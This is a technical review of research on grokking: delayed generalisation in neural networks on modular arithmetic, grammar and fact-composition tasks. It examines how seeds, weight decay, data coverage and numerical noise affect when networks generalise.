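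Softmax collapse explains why grokking sometimes fails to happen, so it is compatible with the other explanations. It also suggests a further role for weight decay, which keeps the scores from growing until the gradients vanish. The claim about the delay conflicts more with the other explanations, but it can't hold for every case. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking in networks trained to minimise squared error, which involves no softmax and doesn't keep falling as the scores grow. Prieto and colleagues object that the lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why arithmetic makes networks lazy.

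### The part played by the task

The way the experiments present numbers may partly answer that objection. Prieto and colleagues normally gave each number its own input, which makes sums easy to memorise. When they instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, accuracy on the training and test sums rose together, without weight decay. Whether the same arithmetic task produces grokking can therefore depend on how the numbers are encoded.

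Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation of why ordinary starting weights lead to grokking on arithmetic but not on images. For addition with $p$ numbers, a network has to learn roughly $p^2$ separate cases if its internal representation of the numbers is poor, but only about $p$ if it is good. Starting weights that suit the poor representation are then too large for the good one. Images of digits are already in a usable form, so the network gains less from finding a better representation.

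Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. Linear regression has fixed features, so the move from lazy to rich learning can't explain every case of delayed generalisation. For modular arithmetic, Truong and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a method that learns features without a neural network or gradient descent grokked and arrived at the same trigonometric algorithm. That result fits well with the view that models are slow to generalise on arithmetic tasks because useful features take time to find.

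Ootani changed the task while keeping the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay fixed. In modular addition, a symbol normally stands for the same number whether it comes first or second, but Ootani gave some symbols different meanings in the two positions. When the meanings matched, all 12 runs grokked at each of the three network sizes. When the two sets of meanings were four swaps apart, seven of 12 runs grokked in the smallest network, two in the middle one and none in the largest. At lower learning rates, still at most one of 12 runs grokked in the largest network.

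If weight decay and learning rate alone determined the delay, it would be the same for both versions of the task. The mismatch presumably makes a shared representation of the numbers harder to find, although Ootani did not establish what the networks learned instead.

Some failures to generalise reflect missing information in the training data rather than a delay. In another experiment, Ootani withheld every sum with a particular number in one position, so the training data didn't show what that number's symbol meant there. With one such number withheld, the best possible accuracy on the test sums was 71%, and with three it was 14%. Across 144 runs with networks of different sizes, none significantly exceeded the limit for its training data.

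## How much does grokking depend on the random seed?

A seed can affect when a network groks and whether it groks at all. These effects are hard to tell apart because every experiment stops at some point. When Truong and colleagues mixed the internal vectors of their networks, two of 30 runs had not grokked by step 50,000. Those runs may have been stuck or may have needed a little more training.

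### Variation in timing

The largest recent survey of grokking times is by Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. It covers 384 combinations of settings for small fully connected networks, which have no attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that trained without diverging, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted a formula to the step at which test accuracy first passed 95%:

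$$T_{\text{grok}}\approx\frac{C}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.50}\,H^{0.27}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $D$ the share of the table used for training, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the width of the network. Doubling the training data makes grokking about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times faster. Kataria tested an extended version of the formula by leaving out all runs with one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

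Each combination had only one seed, so Kataria reran ten of them with five seeds each. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8%. Kataria puts the maximum at 18%, for a combination with weak weight decay and a low learning rate, close to the boundary where grokking stops happening within the budget. But the paper's table of reruns omits that combination and lists another at 68%, where one of the five seeds never grokked. The median is therefore more trustworthy than the reported maximum.

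Kataria also estimates that the starting weights account for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. That figure is small partly because the settings varied so much between runs. Among runs with identical settings, the seed and numerical noise account for all of the variance.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They assume that weight decay shrinks the squared weight norm $V$ at a steady rate and that the network generalises when $V$ falls to a threshold $V_\star$:

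$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

$V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm when the network has just fitted its training data. The factor $\kappa$ corrects for the slower shrinking of weights under AdamW, the usual way of combining Adam with weight decay. It is about 0.25 for a one-layer transformer, whose weights shrink about four times more slowly than under plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1, $V_{\text{mem}}$ near 11,900 and $V_\star$ near 2,500, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

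Truong and colleagues set $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ from one combination of settings, then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays differed by a factor of up to 41, and the average error was 17.7%. Delays differ by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so the formula is about as accurate as it can be without predicting the effect of individual seeds. It is less accurate when the modulus changes too, with an average error of 67% at modulus 53.

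They also froze the weight norm in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others, each time after the network had fitted its training data. None of these six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three unaltered runs did. This supports the formula for that set-up, but other networks have grokked without weight decay and with growing weights.

Truong and colleagues' earlier study of spectral entropy, their measure of how evenly a network's internal vectors spread out, forecasts the remaining time during a run. If $\tilde H$ is the current entropy, the remaining number of steps is roughly

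$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.75, the network is predicted to grok in about 9,700 steps, and at 0.70 in about 4,700. The 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction, so at 0.70 the network might be about to grok or might need more than 10,000 steps.

The fit explains 54% of the variance in remaining time. Truong and colleagues attribute the other 46% mainly to differences between seeds, but we can't treat it as the seed's share of the variation in grokking time. They fitted the remaining time at more than 1,400 checkpoints from only ten runs, and much of its variation comes from each run getting closer to its end. A curve of the wrong shape would also leave variance unexplained.

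The forecasts were tested by fitting the formula to nine seeds and predicting the tenth. At the last checkpoint before grokking, they were off by 3.2% on average. A low error is easy to achieve that late, because checkpoints were 200 steps apart and grokking took 14,360 steps on average. Simply forecasting grokking at the next checkpoint would also have been off by very little. The error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before grokking, which is a more useful result, although it would count a forecast that was only briefly close to the right value.

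Five runs with identical settings but different seeds grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. The coefficient of variation of these times is 49%, or 12% without the slowest run, compared with Kataria's median of 8%. These networks trained in small batches, so the seed also changed the order of the examples, which it could not do in Kataria's networks because they trained on all of their data at every step. These networks also trained on only 20% of the table, compared with at least 30% for Kataria's.

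### Coverage and weight decay

Ootani's July 2026 study measures how often a small network groks within a fixed number of epochs. The network is a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights and vectors of 16 numbers. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changes only the order of the examples and, in some tasks, which examples the network trains on. The results therefore don't show how much grokking depends on the starting weights.

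Ootani first varied coverage, the share of all possible inputs that appear in training. The table shows how many runs grokked on tasks with four input digits and 10,000 possible inputs.

| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$ modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$ modulo 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$ modulo 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
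| $(a+b)\cdot(c+d)$ modulo 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On each task, all or nearly all seeds fail at one level of coverage, and all succeed at some higher level. The seed matters between those levels. For example, when Ootani ran the fourth task at 20% coverage with ten seeds instead of three, three of the ten runs grokked.

Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on the number of possible answers. Results on a smaller task, $a\cdot b+c$, support this at 60% coverage, where all runs grokked for moduli up to 8, half for 9 and three in ten for 10. At 30% coverage, however, no run grokked modulo 5 but all ten did modulo 6, so the number of answers is only a rough guide near the threshold.

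Splitting a task into parts can determine whether networks learn it reliably. A single network trained on 160 examples of $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$ modulo 10 never grokked in ten runs. Ootani then divided the same 160 examples equally between two networks, one that multiplies and one that adds. With a weight decay of 0.1, the pair passed the 70% accuracy threshold in all ten runs. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the combined task, but 80 examples cover 80% of each smaller one. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate results still failed every time, so the extra information in the pair's training data isn't enough to explain the gain. But many of the pairs relied on memorised sums, so their success is not always grokking in the usual sense.

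Weight decay changed the grok-rate just as strongly. These runs are on addition modulo 10 with 80% coverage.

| Weight decay | Grok-rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 22% to 32% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Ootani says every row is based on ten seeds, but 27% isn't a possible result with ten seeds. It matches 81 of 300 runs in another experiment with the same settings, and the interval in the table is calculated on the assumption that the figure comes from those runs. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the rise at 0.1 is unlikely to be.

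Training for longer can greatly change these rates. In Ootani's September study, most networks of the same size grokked at a weight decay of 0.01 when trained from scratch for up to 15,000 epochs instead of at most 1,500. Many of the networks that failed in July might therefore have grokked with more training, although the missing pretraining could also explain the change. Ootani now considers the rise and fall with weight decay specific to the July set-up. The September study did not retest a weight decay of 1.0, so the fall to 0% remains unchecked.

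That study also shows how much a grok-rate can depend on when training stops. On the addition task where the two sets of symbol meanings are four swaps apart, the estimated median time for the smallest network was 14,200 epochs. If Ootani had stopped training at 14,000 epochs, fewer than half of that network's runs would have counted as grokking. But more time doesn't always help. The largest network grokked in only one of 12 runs on this task, even with 45,000 epochs.

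### The order of addition

Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers a computer can represent near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 3 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and neither does adding another 3. But if the computer adds the two 3s first, it gets 6, and the total rounds up to 100,000,008.

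The number of processor threads affects the order of additions, because each thread adds up part of a sum. Ootani compared one thread with four on addition modulo 10, and this change alone altered the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Accuracy fell from 80% to 0% for one seed and rose from 25% to 100% for another. Overall, 74 runs grokked with one thread and 81 with four, and the confidence interval for the difference extends to a few percentage points at most. Four and 16 threads gave identical results, because the additions happened in the same order.

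Moving from a CPU to a GPU had a similar effect. Of 100 seeds, 19 changed outcome, but the number that grokked was nearly the same (86 and 85). This comparison used a weight decay of 0.1, where most runs grok, while the thread comparison used 0.01, where most fail to.

The seed influenced the outcome more clearly in the thread comparison than in the device comparison, although Ootani treats both results as the same kind of fragility because similar shares of seeds flipped (16% and 19%). If a seed's two outcomes were unrelated, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have flipped in the thread comparison. Only 49 did, so the seed still had a strong influence. In the device comparison, about 25 of 100 would have flipped by chance, not many more than the 19 that did. Of the 86 seeds that grokked on the ordinary processor, 76 (88%) also grokked on the graphics processor, and of the 14 that didn't, 9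 (64%) grokked on the graphics processor.

Ootani's scoring method probably adds some flips. Training uses 80% of a 100-sum table, which leaves 20 sums for the test. The 70% threshold therefore means 14 correct answers, and one more or fewer can change whether a run passes. Each run is also scored by its best accuracy at any point, and Ootani warns in the September study that the best of many noisy tests will often be too high. Moving the threshold to 60% or 80% gave between 45 and 62 flips in the thread comparison and between 8 and 23 in the device comparison. Borderline scores can't explain all the flips, since a seed's best accuracy changed by an average of 17 percentage points in the thread comparison.

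### Three stories from early runs

Ootani's early results had suggested three clear findings, all of which turned out to be wrong.

One claim was that $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$ modulo 10 was too hard for such a small network, because the network never grokked it at about 8% coverage. Another was that changing the number of threads could suppress grokking, based on a drop from 95% to 55%. The last was that running on a GPU suppressed it, based on a result of 45% compared with 95% on a CPU. Ootani calls these percentages grok-rates, but a grok-rate can't be measured from a single run. They are probably accuracies on the 20 test sums, where 95% is 19 correct answers and 55% is 11.

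The thread and device effects disappeared in the comparisons of 300 and 100 seeds. Ootani describes the supposed limit on difficulty as a seed effect too, but more training data overturned it, not more seeds. All ten seeds had failed in the original test, so running more at the same coverage would probably have made the limit look even firmer. Repeating a run with many seeds reduces the influence of chance, but it can't establish that a result holds in other settings.

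### Early forks in training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for the point where runs with different seeds begin to diverge. They trained 40 seeds on each of several tasks and recorded 14 simple statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance, at every checkpoint. To map the routes that runs take through training, they then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a small number of states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another.

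On modular addition, all runs started in the same state and eventually generalised. Some moved directly to the state in which they generalised, while others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. The routes split as runs left the first state. The weight norm fell by a moderate amount on the fast route, and by either less or more on the slow routes.

Hu and colleagues accounted for 98% of the variance in convergence time using the share of training that a run spent in each state. They measured those shares over the whole run, so this is not a forecast, and a run that spends longer in a slow state will naturally finish later. The early fork is more informative because it suggests that a few short runs could be enough to tell whether a set-up is sensitive to the seed.

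That sensitivity changed with the network's design and training settings. Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, and used smaller batches. (A figure caption also mentions a lower learning rate.) The transformer then learned modular addition about 30 times faster, and all 40 seeds took the same route. Hu and colleagues also made an image classifier more sensitive to the seed by removing two components that stabilise training. Its runs had all followed one route, but after the change some took a detour and needed about 7,300 steps on average instead of 3,500.

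These experiments concern how long networks take to generalise. They don't show that stable training would rescue runs with too little data.

### How small and large variation fit together

The seed may have the same small effect in two experiments, yet change grokking time by 8% in one and determine whether the network groks before training ends in the other. As an invented example, suppose the pressure towards the general solution is $m$, the seed adds a small amount $s$, and grokking takes $10{,}000/(m+s)$ steps. If $m+s$ is zero or negative, the network never groks. If training stops at 15,000 steps, the network groks in time only when $m+s$ is at least $2/3$. The same $s$ therefore changes the grokking time slightly when $m$ is well above $2/3$, but can determine whether the run succeeds when $m$ is close to $2/3$.

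| $m$ | Unlucky seed ($s=-0.5$) | Average seed ($s=0$) | Lucky seed ($s=0.5$) | Grok in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,053 | 1,000 | 952 | All three |
| 2 | 6,667 | 5,000 | 4,000 | All three |
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6,667 | Two |
| 0.4 | Never | 25,000 | 11,111 | One |

The seed has the same influence in every row. Far from the threshold, it changes the grokking time by about 5%, but close to the threshold, the run with the unlucky seed fails. A short training budget can also make some runs fail when there is no real threshold. If grokking times vary by only 10% around 10,000 steps, nearly all runs will grok within a budget of 15,000 steps, but only about half will within 10,000.

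Most of the evidence fits this picture. Power and colleagues found that grokking time rises steeply as the training set approaches its smallest workable size, so slight differences between seeds should matter most there. Kataria's reruns mostly used settings where all five seeds grokked, while Ootani's seeds gave different results at intermediate coverage. The rerun with 68% variation fits less well, because it used almost the whole table and strong weight decay. It may have been close to a different boundary, where weight decay is too strong for stable training, but five seeds are too few to show this.

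Kataria's survey finds that fewer than 60% of runs grok at a weight decay of 0.1 and nearly all do at 1.0 or above. But it used one seed per combination of settings, so a failure near the boundary between grokking and not grokking could come from the settings or from an unlucky seed. This makes the boundary's location less certain.

Most of the 2026 studies in this section are preprints. Kataria and Ootani each worked alone, and the two forecasting formulas come from one research group. That group's second set of five seeds gave nearly the same average grokking time as its original ten, but this is not an independent replication. Ootani's September study partly checks the July one and overturns one of its patterns, but it relies on the July results for the effect of numerical noise. Other researchers could easily repeat the noise test, since Ootani has published the code and each run takes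 minutes.

### Generalisation lost after grokking

A network that has grokked may later lose its ability to generalise. In a 2025 study described by Truong and colleagues, Prakash and Martin trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 1,000 examples and about 10 million steps. The network generalised late, as in ordinary grokking, but much later its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced, it happened without any reduction in the training data.

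Truong and colleagues saw no such collapse in their networks. Test accuracy stayed at 99% or above after grokking, except for brief dips, and spectral entropy kept falling in all ten main runs. But their runs lasted at most 50,000 steps, about 1/200 the length of Prakash and Martin's, so they were too short to show a collapse that takes millions of steps.

The usual definitions of grokking would also miss a later loss of ability. Kataria and Truong and colleagues record the first time a network passes a threshold, and Ootani's July study records its best score, so a run that later lost the ability entirely would still count as a success. Comparing how often networks trained from different seeds keep the ability would require much longer runs and a test at the end.

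## Is delayed structural generalisation a form of grokking?

Murty and colleagues chose the name "structural grokking" by analogy with the arithmetic experiments. The training curves are similar in that the network fits its training data while one test score stays low, and that score rises much later. Whether the similarity extends beyond the curves depends on what changes inside the network and why the change takes so long.

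| | Classic grokking on arithmetic | Structural grokking on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated before the rise | Accuracy on the training examples | Training loss, and accuracy on unseen ID examples |
| What the late test measures | Unseen examples of the training task | Examples with a structure kept out of the task |
| Typical score before the rise | Low, often close to guessing | 0%, far below guessing |
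| Competing solutions | Memorised answers and a general method | Two general rules |
| Weight decay | Usually helps, but not always necessary | Effect on the delay unknown |
| Weight norm | Falls in some networks, rises in others | Rises whether or not the network generalises |
| Single runs | Usually one rise, slow or sudden | One rise, repeated swings or no rise |
| After the rise | Usually lasts, at least for as long as most studies train | Many runs lose the gain again |

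The clearest difference is in the first row. Murty and colleagues describe their networks as shifting from memorisation to generalisation, and by memorisation they mean high ID accuracy with poor OOD accuracy. In the arithmetic literature, a network that has only memorised fails on unseen examples of the same kind as its training data. The grammar networks succeed on such examples before structural grokking begins, so by that standard they have already generalised.

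Their OOD score before the rise, far below guessing, shows that they also follow a definite rule.

Weight norm does not cleanly separate delayed structural generalisation from classic grokking. On the grammar tasks, it did not identify which network depths generalised, but some arithmetic networks also grok while their norm is rising. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests the role of the norm more directly in classic grokking. An extra training objective that encouraged structured representations made the weight norm two to three times larger, and networks generalised at norms where ordinary training could not. When ordinary training followed exactly the same norm at every step, none of 15 runs generalised. Matching the norm was therefore not enough to cause grokking, even on the kind of task where the norm seemed most important.

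There is little evidence for comparing the role of weight decay. Murty and colleagues used AdamW, which can apply weight decay, but they do not report comparing different strengths. The closest evidence comes from the bracket classifiers, where weight decay favoured the nesting rule at one depth and the counting rule at others.

### The case for one phenomenon

Qin and colleagues propose that memorisation is just one more rule that fits the training data. Suppose two solutions, $f$ and $g$, agree on every training example, and a test set contains examples on which they differ:

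$$f(x)=g(x)\ \text{for all training } x,\qquad f(x)\neq g(x)\ \text{for some test } x.$$

If a network first uses $f$ and later changes to $g$, training accuracy stays the same and test accuracy rises. In classic grokking, $f$ is a table of memorised answers, and the test can be a random sample of the same task. In structural grokking, $f$ is the linear rule, and the test has to contain new structures because $f$ and $g$ agree on everything else. On this view, whether the test is ID or OOD depends only on where $f$ and $g$ disagree.

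The proposal also links the two literatures' findings on training data. In the grammar experiments, networks were stable when trained on either very few syntax trees or many, but they learned a general rule only with many. Qin and colleagues suggest that intermediate numbers of trees, where training was unstable, could produce grokking. They compare this with earlier findings that classic grokking needs a large enough training set, a comparison they base on larger sets usually being more diverse.

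There is some evidence that delayed structural generalisation is a form of grokking. In both modular addition and question formation, researchers found the eventual solution forming inside the network well before the test score rose.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) describes a possible shared cause of the delay. To generalise on the paper's task, a transformer must concentrate its attention on the informative input positions. But once the feed-forward part of the network has memorised the answers, little error remains to train the attention. The paper calls this period the explaining-away plateau and identifies it as the main source of the delay. It also reports that an intervention on the attention distribution could speed up or prevent grokking.

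Something similar could happen in question formation. Once the linear rule gives the right first word for every training question, that word provides almost no error signal to strengthen the hierarchical rule. However, the paper's proof covers a single-layer transformer on a different task. The grammar networks also still get a training signal from the statements, so the memorising part can't block all the useful gradients in the same way.

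### The case against

The definition with $f$ and $g$ covers any change between two solutions that fit the same data. It doesn't explain why the network learns $f$ first, why it later switches to $g$, or why the switch takes so long. Qin and colleagues extend their framework to the sudden appearance of abilities in large models and to networks that generalise well despite fitting noisy data. The framework could correctly describe all these cases even if they have different causes.

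Circuit efficiency, the best-supported explanation of why arithmetic networks leave $f$, doesn't easily extend to the linear rule. It relies on memorisation becoming less efficient as the dataset grows, but the linear rule doesn't store examples. The circuit for moving the first auxiliary needn't be larger for 200,000 questions than for 50,000, and the same is true of the circuit for moving the main one. So there is no obvious reason why adding ambiguous questions of the same kind would make the network change rules.

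This difference leads to a testable prediction. On arithmetic, a slightly smaller training set can greatly lengthen the delay. If structural grokking has another cause, changing the number of questions should matter much less, as long as the mix of sentence structures stays the same and the network has enough examples to learn both rules. Murty and colleagues say they did not study the effect of training-set size.

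The comparison between diversity and critical dataset size is also imperfect. Near the critical size, arithmetic networks can stay at middling accuracy, whereas the accuracy of grammar networks swings at intermediate diversity. At low diversity, grammar networks memorise sentence structures rather than individual examples.

Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiment would be a stronger test. A researcher could take a network that follows the hierarchical rule after training on 50 trees and continue training it on only three trees. If circuit efficiency explains the diversity results, OOD accuracy should fall, and the number of trees at which it starts to fall should hardly depend on the strength of weight decay.

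### Does the delay need competing data?

Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to competition between sentences that favour the linear rule and those that favour the hierarchical rule. If either group is missing, they write, a network learns one rule immediately.

The data-mixture experiments show that runs are more often stable when one type of copied statement dominates the data. This doesn't mean that those runs generalise sooner, because stability is measured by total variation, which doesn't depend on when accuracy rises. The appendix that shows the delay covers only runs on the original mixed data, so it offers no comparison with a homogeneous dataset.

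The runs with 99% right-branching copies can't answer the question because they end with the linear rule, so there is no later transition whose timing could be measured.

The runs with only centre-embedded copies are more relevant, since in most of them the model learns the hierarchical rule. But even these datasets still involve competition, because all the questions come from right-branching statements.

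The best support comes from Ahuja and colleagues, whose network generalised quickly once they added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. But besides removing a competing group of sentences, these examples show the network which auxiliary to move in the disputed cases.

The bracket task is a possible counterexample. Murty and colleagues drew all their training strings from one language of nested brackets, without separate groups to favour different rules, and OOD accuracy still rose late. One could reply that strings with shallow nesting favour a simpler rule and strings with deep nesting favour the correct one. But most datasets contain both easy and hard examples, so counting such a division as competition would make the claim very difficult to disprove.

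Competition between subsets of the data also can't explain the delay in classic grokking. In modular addition, the training set is a random part of one table, and no group of sums favours memorisation while another favours the trigonometric algorithm. If competition explains both kinds of delay, the competition must be between solutions, which can occur without competing subsets.

Tense inflection would allow a direct test, because all its training sentences can be ambiguous and centre-embedded. Researchers could train the same 50 seeds on a homogeneous dataset of such sentences and on a mixed dataset of the same size, then test both groups on centre-embedded sentences. For each run, they would record when ID accuracy reaches 99% and when OOD accuracy passes 95% for good. If the claim is right, the gap between these two points should almost disappear on the homogeneous data. If the gap is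 only shorter than on the mixed data, the result would show only that competition adds to the delay.

The mixed dataset has to show a delay on this test, or there is no delay to remove. Checkpoints also have to be close together at the start, since saving one every 2,000 steps would give only about five before the loss flattens. Runs that never generalise should stay in the analysis, counted as unfinished, since leaving them out would make generalisation look faster on a dataset with many failures.

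### Combining and comparing facts

Experiments on factual reasoning help answer this question because they include an ID test and an OOD test that can behave differently in the same run. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts individually, in statements like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". It also contained many compositions, which chain two facts and leave out the entity that links them, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

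They kept 5% of the facts out of all the training compositions. The ID test uses new compositions of the other facts, and the OOD test uses compositions of the withheld ones. This OOD test differs from the grammar one because the form of the question is familiar and only the facts are new to that form.

Training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000, when in-distribution (ID) accuracy had not exceeded 9.2%. ID accuracy then rose to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps. The network had grokked in the classic sense, but it had not generalised structurally, since out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

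To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced internal vectors with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Training never uses a withheld fact as the second step, so the upper layers get no training signal to store it. When they made the lower and upper halves share their weights, OOD accuracy rose, though much more slowly than ID accuracy.

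On a second task, the same kind of network had to compare two entities, for example to decide which is younger. It again generalised late, but passed both the ID and the OOD test. The network looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, where it stores all the facts, including the withheld ones. A network that generalises late on the ID test can therefore pass or fail an OOD test, depending on whether the solution it has learned can be used on the OOD examples.

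### Coverage and efficiency

Wang and colleagues conclude from their composition experiments that the delay depends on the distribution of the training data rather than its size. Raising $\phi$, the ratio of composed facts to single facts in training, made generalisation faster. At $\phi=18$, ID accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy had saturated, so there was no delay. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change how fast the model generalised relative to how fast it fitted the training data.

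In this set-up, the ratio is also a measure of coverage. After removing the withheld facts, each entity has on average 19 facts that can serve as a second step, so there are about 19 possible compositions for every single fact. The share of them that appears in training is

$$\text{coverage}\approx\frac{\phi}{19}.$$

This gives 38% for the main run, with $\phi=7.2$, and 95% for $\phi=18$. Arithmetic networks also generalise without much delay when training covers most of the table. For a fixed modulus, size and coverage always change together, but adding entities can change one without the other.

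Circuit efficiency explains this pattern fairly well. If there are $N$ single facts, a memorising network stores them and their $\phi N$ compositions. A network that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of the single facts. Memorising therefore requires at least

$$\frac{N+\phi N}{2N}=\frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

times as much storage, which is 4.1 times at $\phi=7.2$ and 9.5 times at $\phi=18$. $N$ cancels, so adding entities doesn't change the comparison. Stronger weight decay also made ID generalisation faster, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the arithmetic explanation extends to another task, but only for the step from memorisation to ID generalisation.

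### Two delays in one run

The OOD test on which Wang and colleagues' transformer scored zero used withheld facts for both steps of a composition. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the steps separately, again with an eight-layer transformer, and found partial success. After the network had generalised to ID compositions, it slowly learned to handle a withheld fact in the first step if the second fact was familiar. It never learned to handle a withheld fact in the second step, even if the first was familiar.

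They then removed certain ID facts from the second step of all training compositions. The network failed on exactly the test questions that needed those facts in the second step, even if it had used them in the first. This fits the explanation that the upper layers store only the facts needed there during training.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports networks that pass through all the stages and succeed on withheld facts in both steps. These networks apply one block of four layers several times, so any fact stored in the block is available at every pass. They first fitted the training set, then generalised to ID compositions, and began to succeed on OOD ones only after ID accuracy was nearly perfect. OOD accuracy took about 7,000 epochs to converge with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation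 as two passes, did not get beyond the ID stage however long it trained.

The first delay in these runs is classic grokking. The second has the timing of structural grokking, because ID accuracy saturates before OOD accuracy rises. Both can occur in a single run, one after the other, which is a strong reason to give them different names. The runs also show that OOD accuracy can rise late without a competing solution like the linear rule, which answers every ID question correctly and every OOD question wrongly. In the composition task, the main obstacle seems to be connecting the withheld facts to a method that already works for other facts.

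### The same curve from different mechanisms

Similar curves can also come from different computations on the same task. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with shared layers on the same kind of composition data. In the standard run, the network fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct middle entity, such as Michelle, began to appear consistently in its intermediate layers on OOD questions. Its final answers became reliable only after a million steps.

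In another run, He and colleagues added training compositions that used the withheld facts only as the second step. OOD accuracy again rose late, but the correct middle entity no longer appeared in the intermediate layers when the network answered correctly. They call this network "fake grokked".

Their method, which reads an intermediate vector as if it were the network's final output, is imperfect. Ye and colleagues could read the middle entity from 92% of the relevant vectors while their network was still memorising, so an entity can be readable without contributing to the answer. A network may also use an entity in a form that the method can't read. But a second test supports the same conclusion. When the networks learned 2,000 new facts, the "fake grokked" one memorised them but failed to combine them with old ones. The standard network could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately,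 though not in the second.

This is a problem for studies that identify grokking by its curve. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) uses data augmentation to induce grokking on questions about real facts from the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset. He and colleagues' result implies that high accuracy on such questions is not enough to show that a network has learned to chain facts.

The term applies even more loosely to language-model pre-training, where there is no fixed training task to saturate. Muckatira and colleagues therefore call the lag they found an analogue of grokking. They also measured how many bits the network needed to encode grammatical phrases it had not seen word for word. Most of the reduction happened during the lag, so the network was still getting better at predicting these phrases, whereas in structural grokking the training loss is already flat at that stage.

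### How much the two have in common

Experiments have established that both delays occur after the network fits its training data, that more than one solution fits those data, and that changing the data can change the outcome. Hidden progress before accuracy rises is also well supported, although the evidence for grammar depends on a pruning method that uses OOD answers. These similarities justify the shared name as a description of the training curves.

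The claim that the two phenomena share a cause still rests on analogy. Direct tests on arithmetic support circuit efficiency, and it explains the ID results on composition, but it does not clearly explain why a network would prefer one grammar rule to another. It might if the statements reduce the weight norm needed for the hierarchical rule, because the network already needs sentence structure to predict their words. That would link the two phenomena much more closely, and it is consistent with the effect of centre-embedded copies. Testing it would require measuring the weight norm that each grammar rule needs, as Varma and colleagues did for memorised and computed sums.

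The swings are the hardest feature to fit into a single account. Theories of classic grokking explain why a network moves to the better solution and stays there. In many grammar runs, the network learns the hierarchical rule and then loses it, even though the training data stays the same. A theory of structural grokking must therefore also explain why the preference for that rule is sometimes too weak to last.

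## Does the same variation appear on other tasks and in larger models?

Experiments on addition can show whether the variation between seeds is specific to grammar. Researchers train a network on short numbers and test whether it can add longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. This is an OOD test because no training example has that many digits.

### Adding longer numbers

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million weights on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that each carry passes to the next digit the network writes, and marked every digit with a symbol for its place. With the best position encoding, the most successful of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit sums right.

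The ten runs had the same data order but different starting weights. After 10,000 steps, all had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums differed widely. Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 networks, combining three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Results varied with the data order even when the starting weights were the same. Some starting weights did well with every order, but three sets are too few to show that some starting weights are consistently better.

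Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training. It mostly rose with the best position encoding and was more erratic with other encodings. In some runs it rose sharply late in training while ID accuracy stayed the same, and this timing matches structural grokking.

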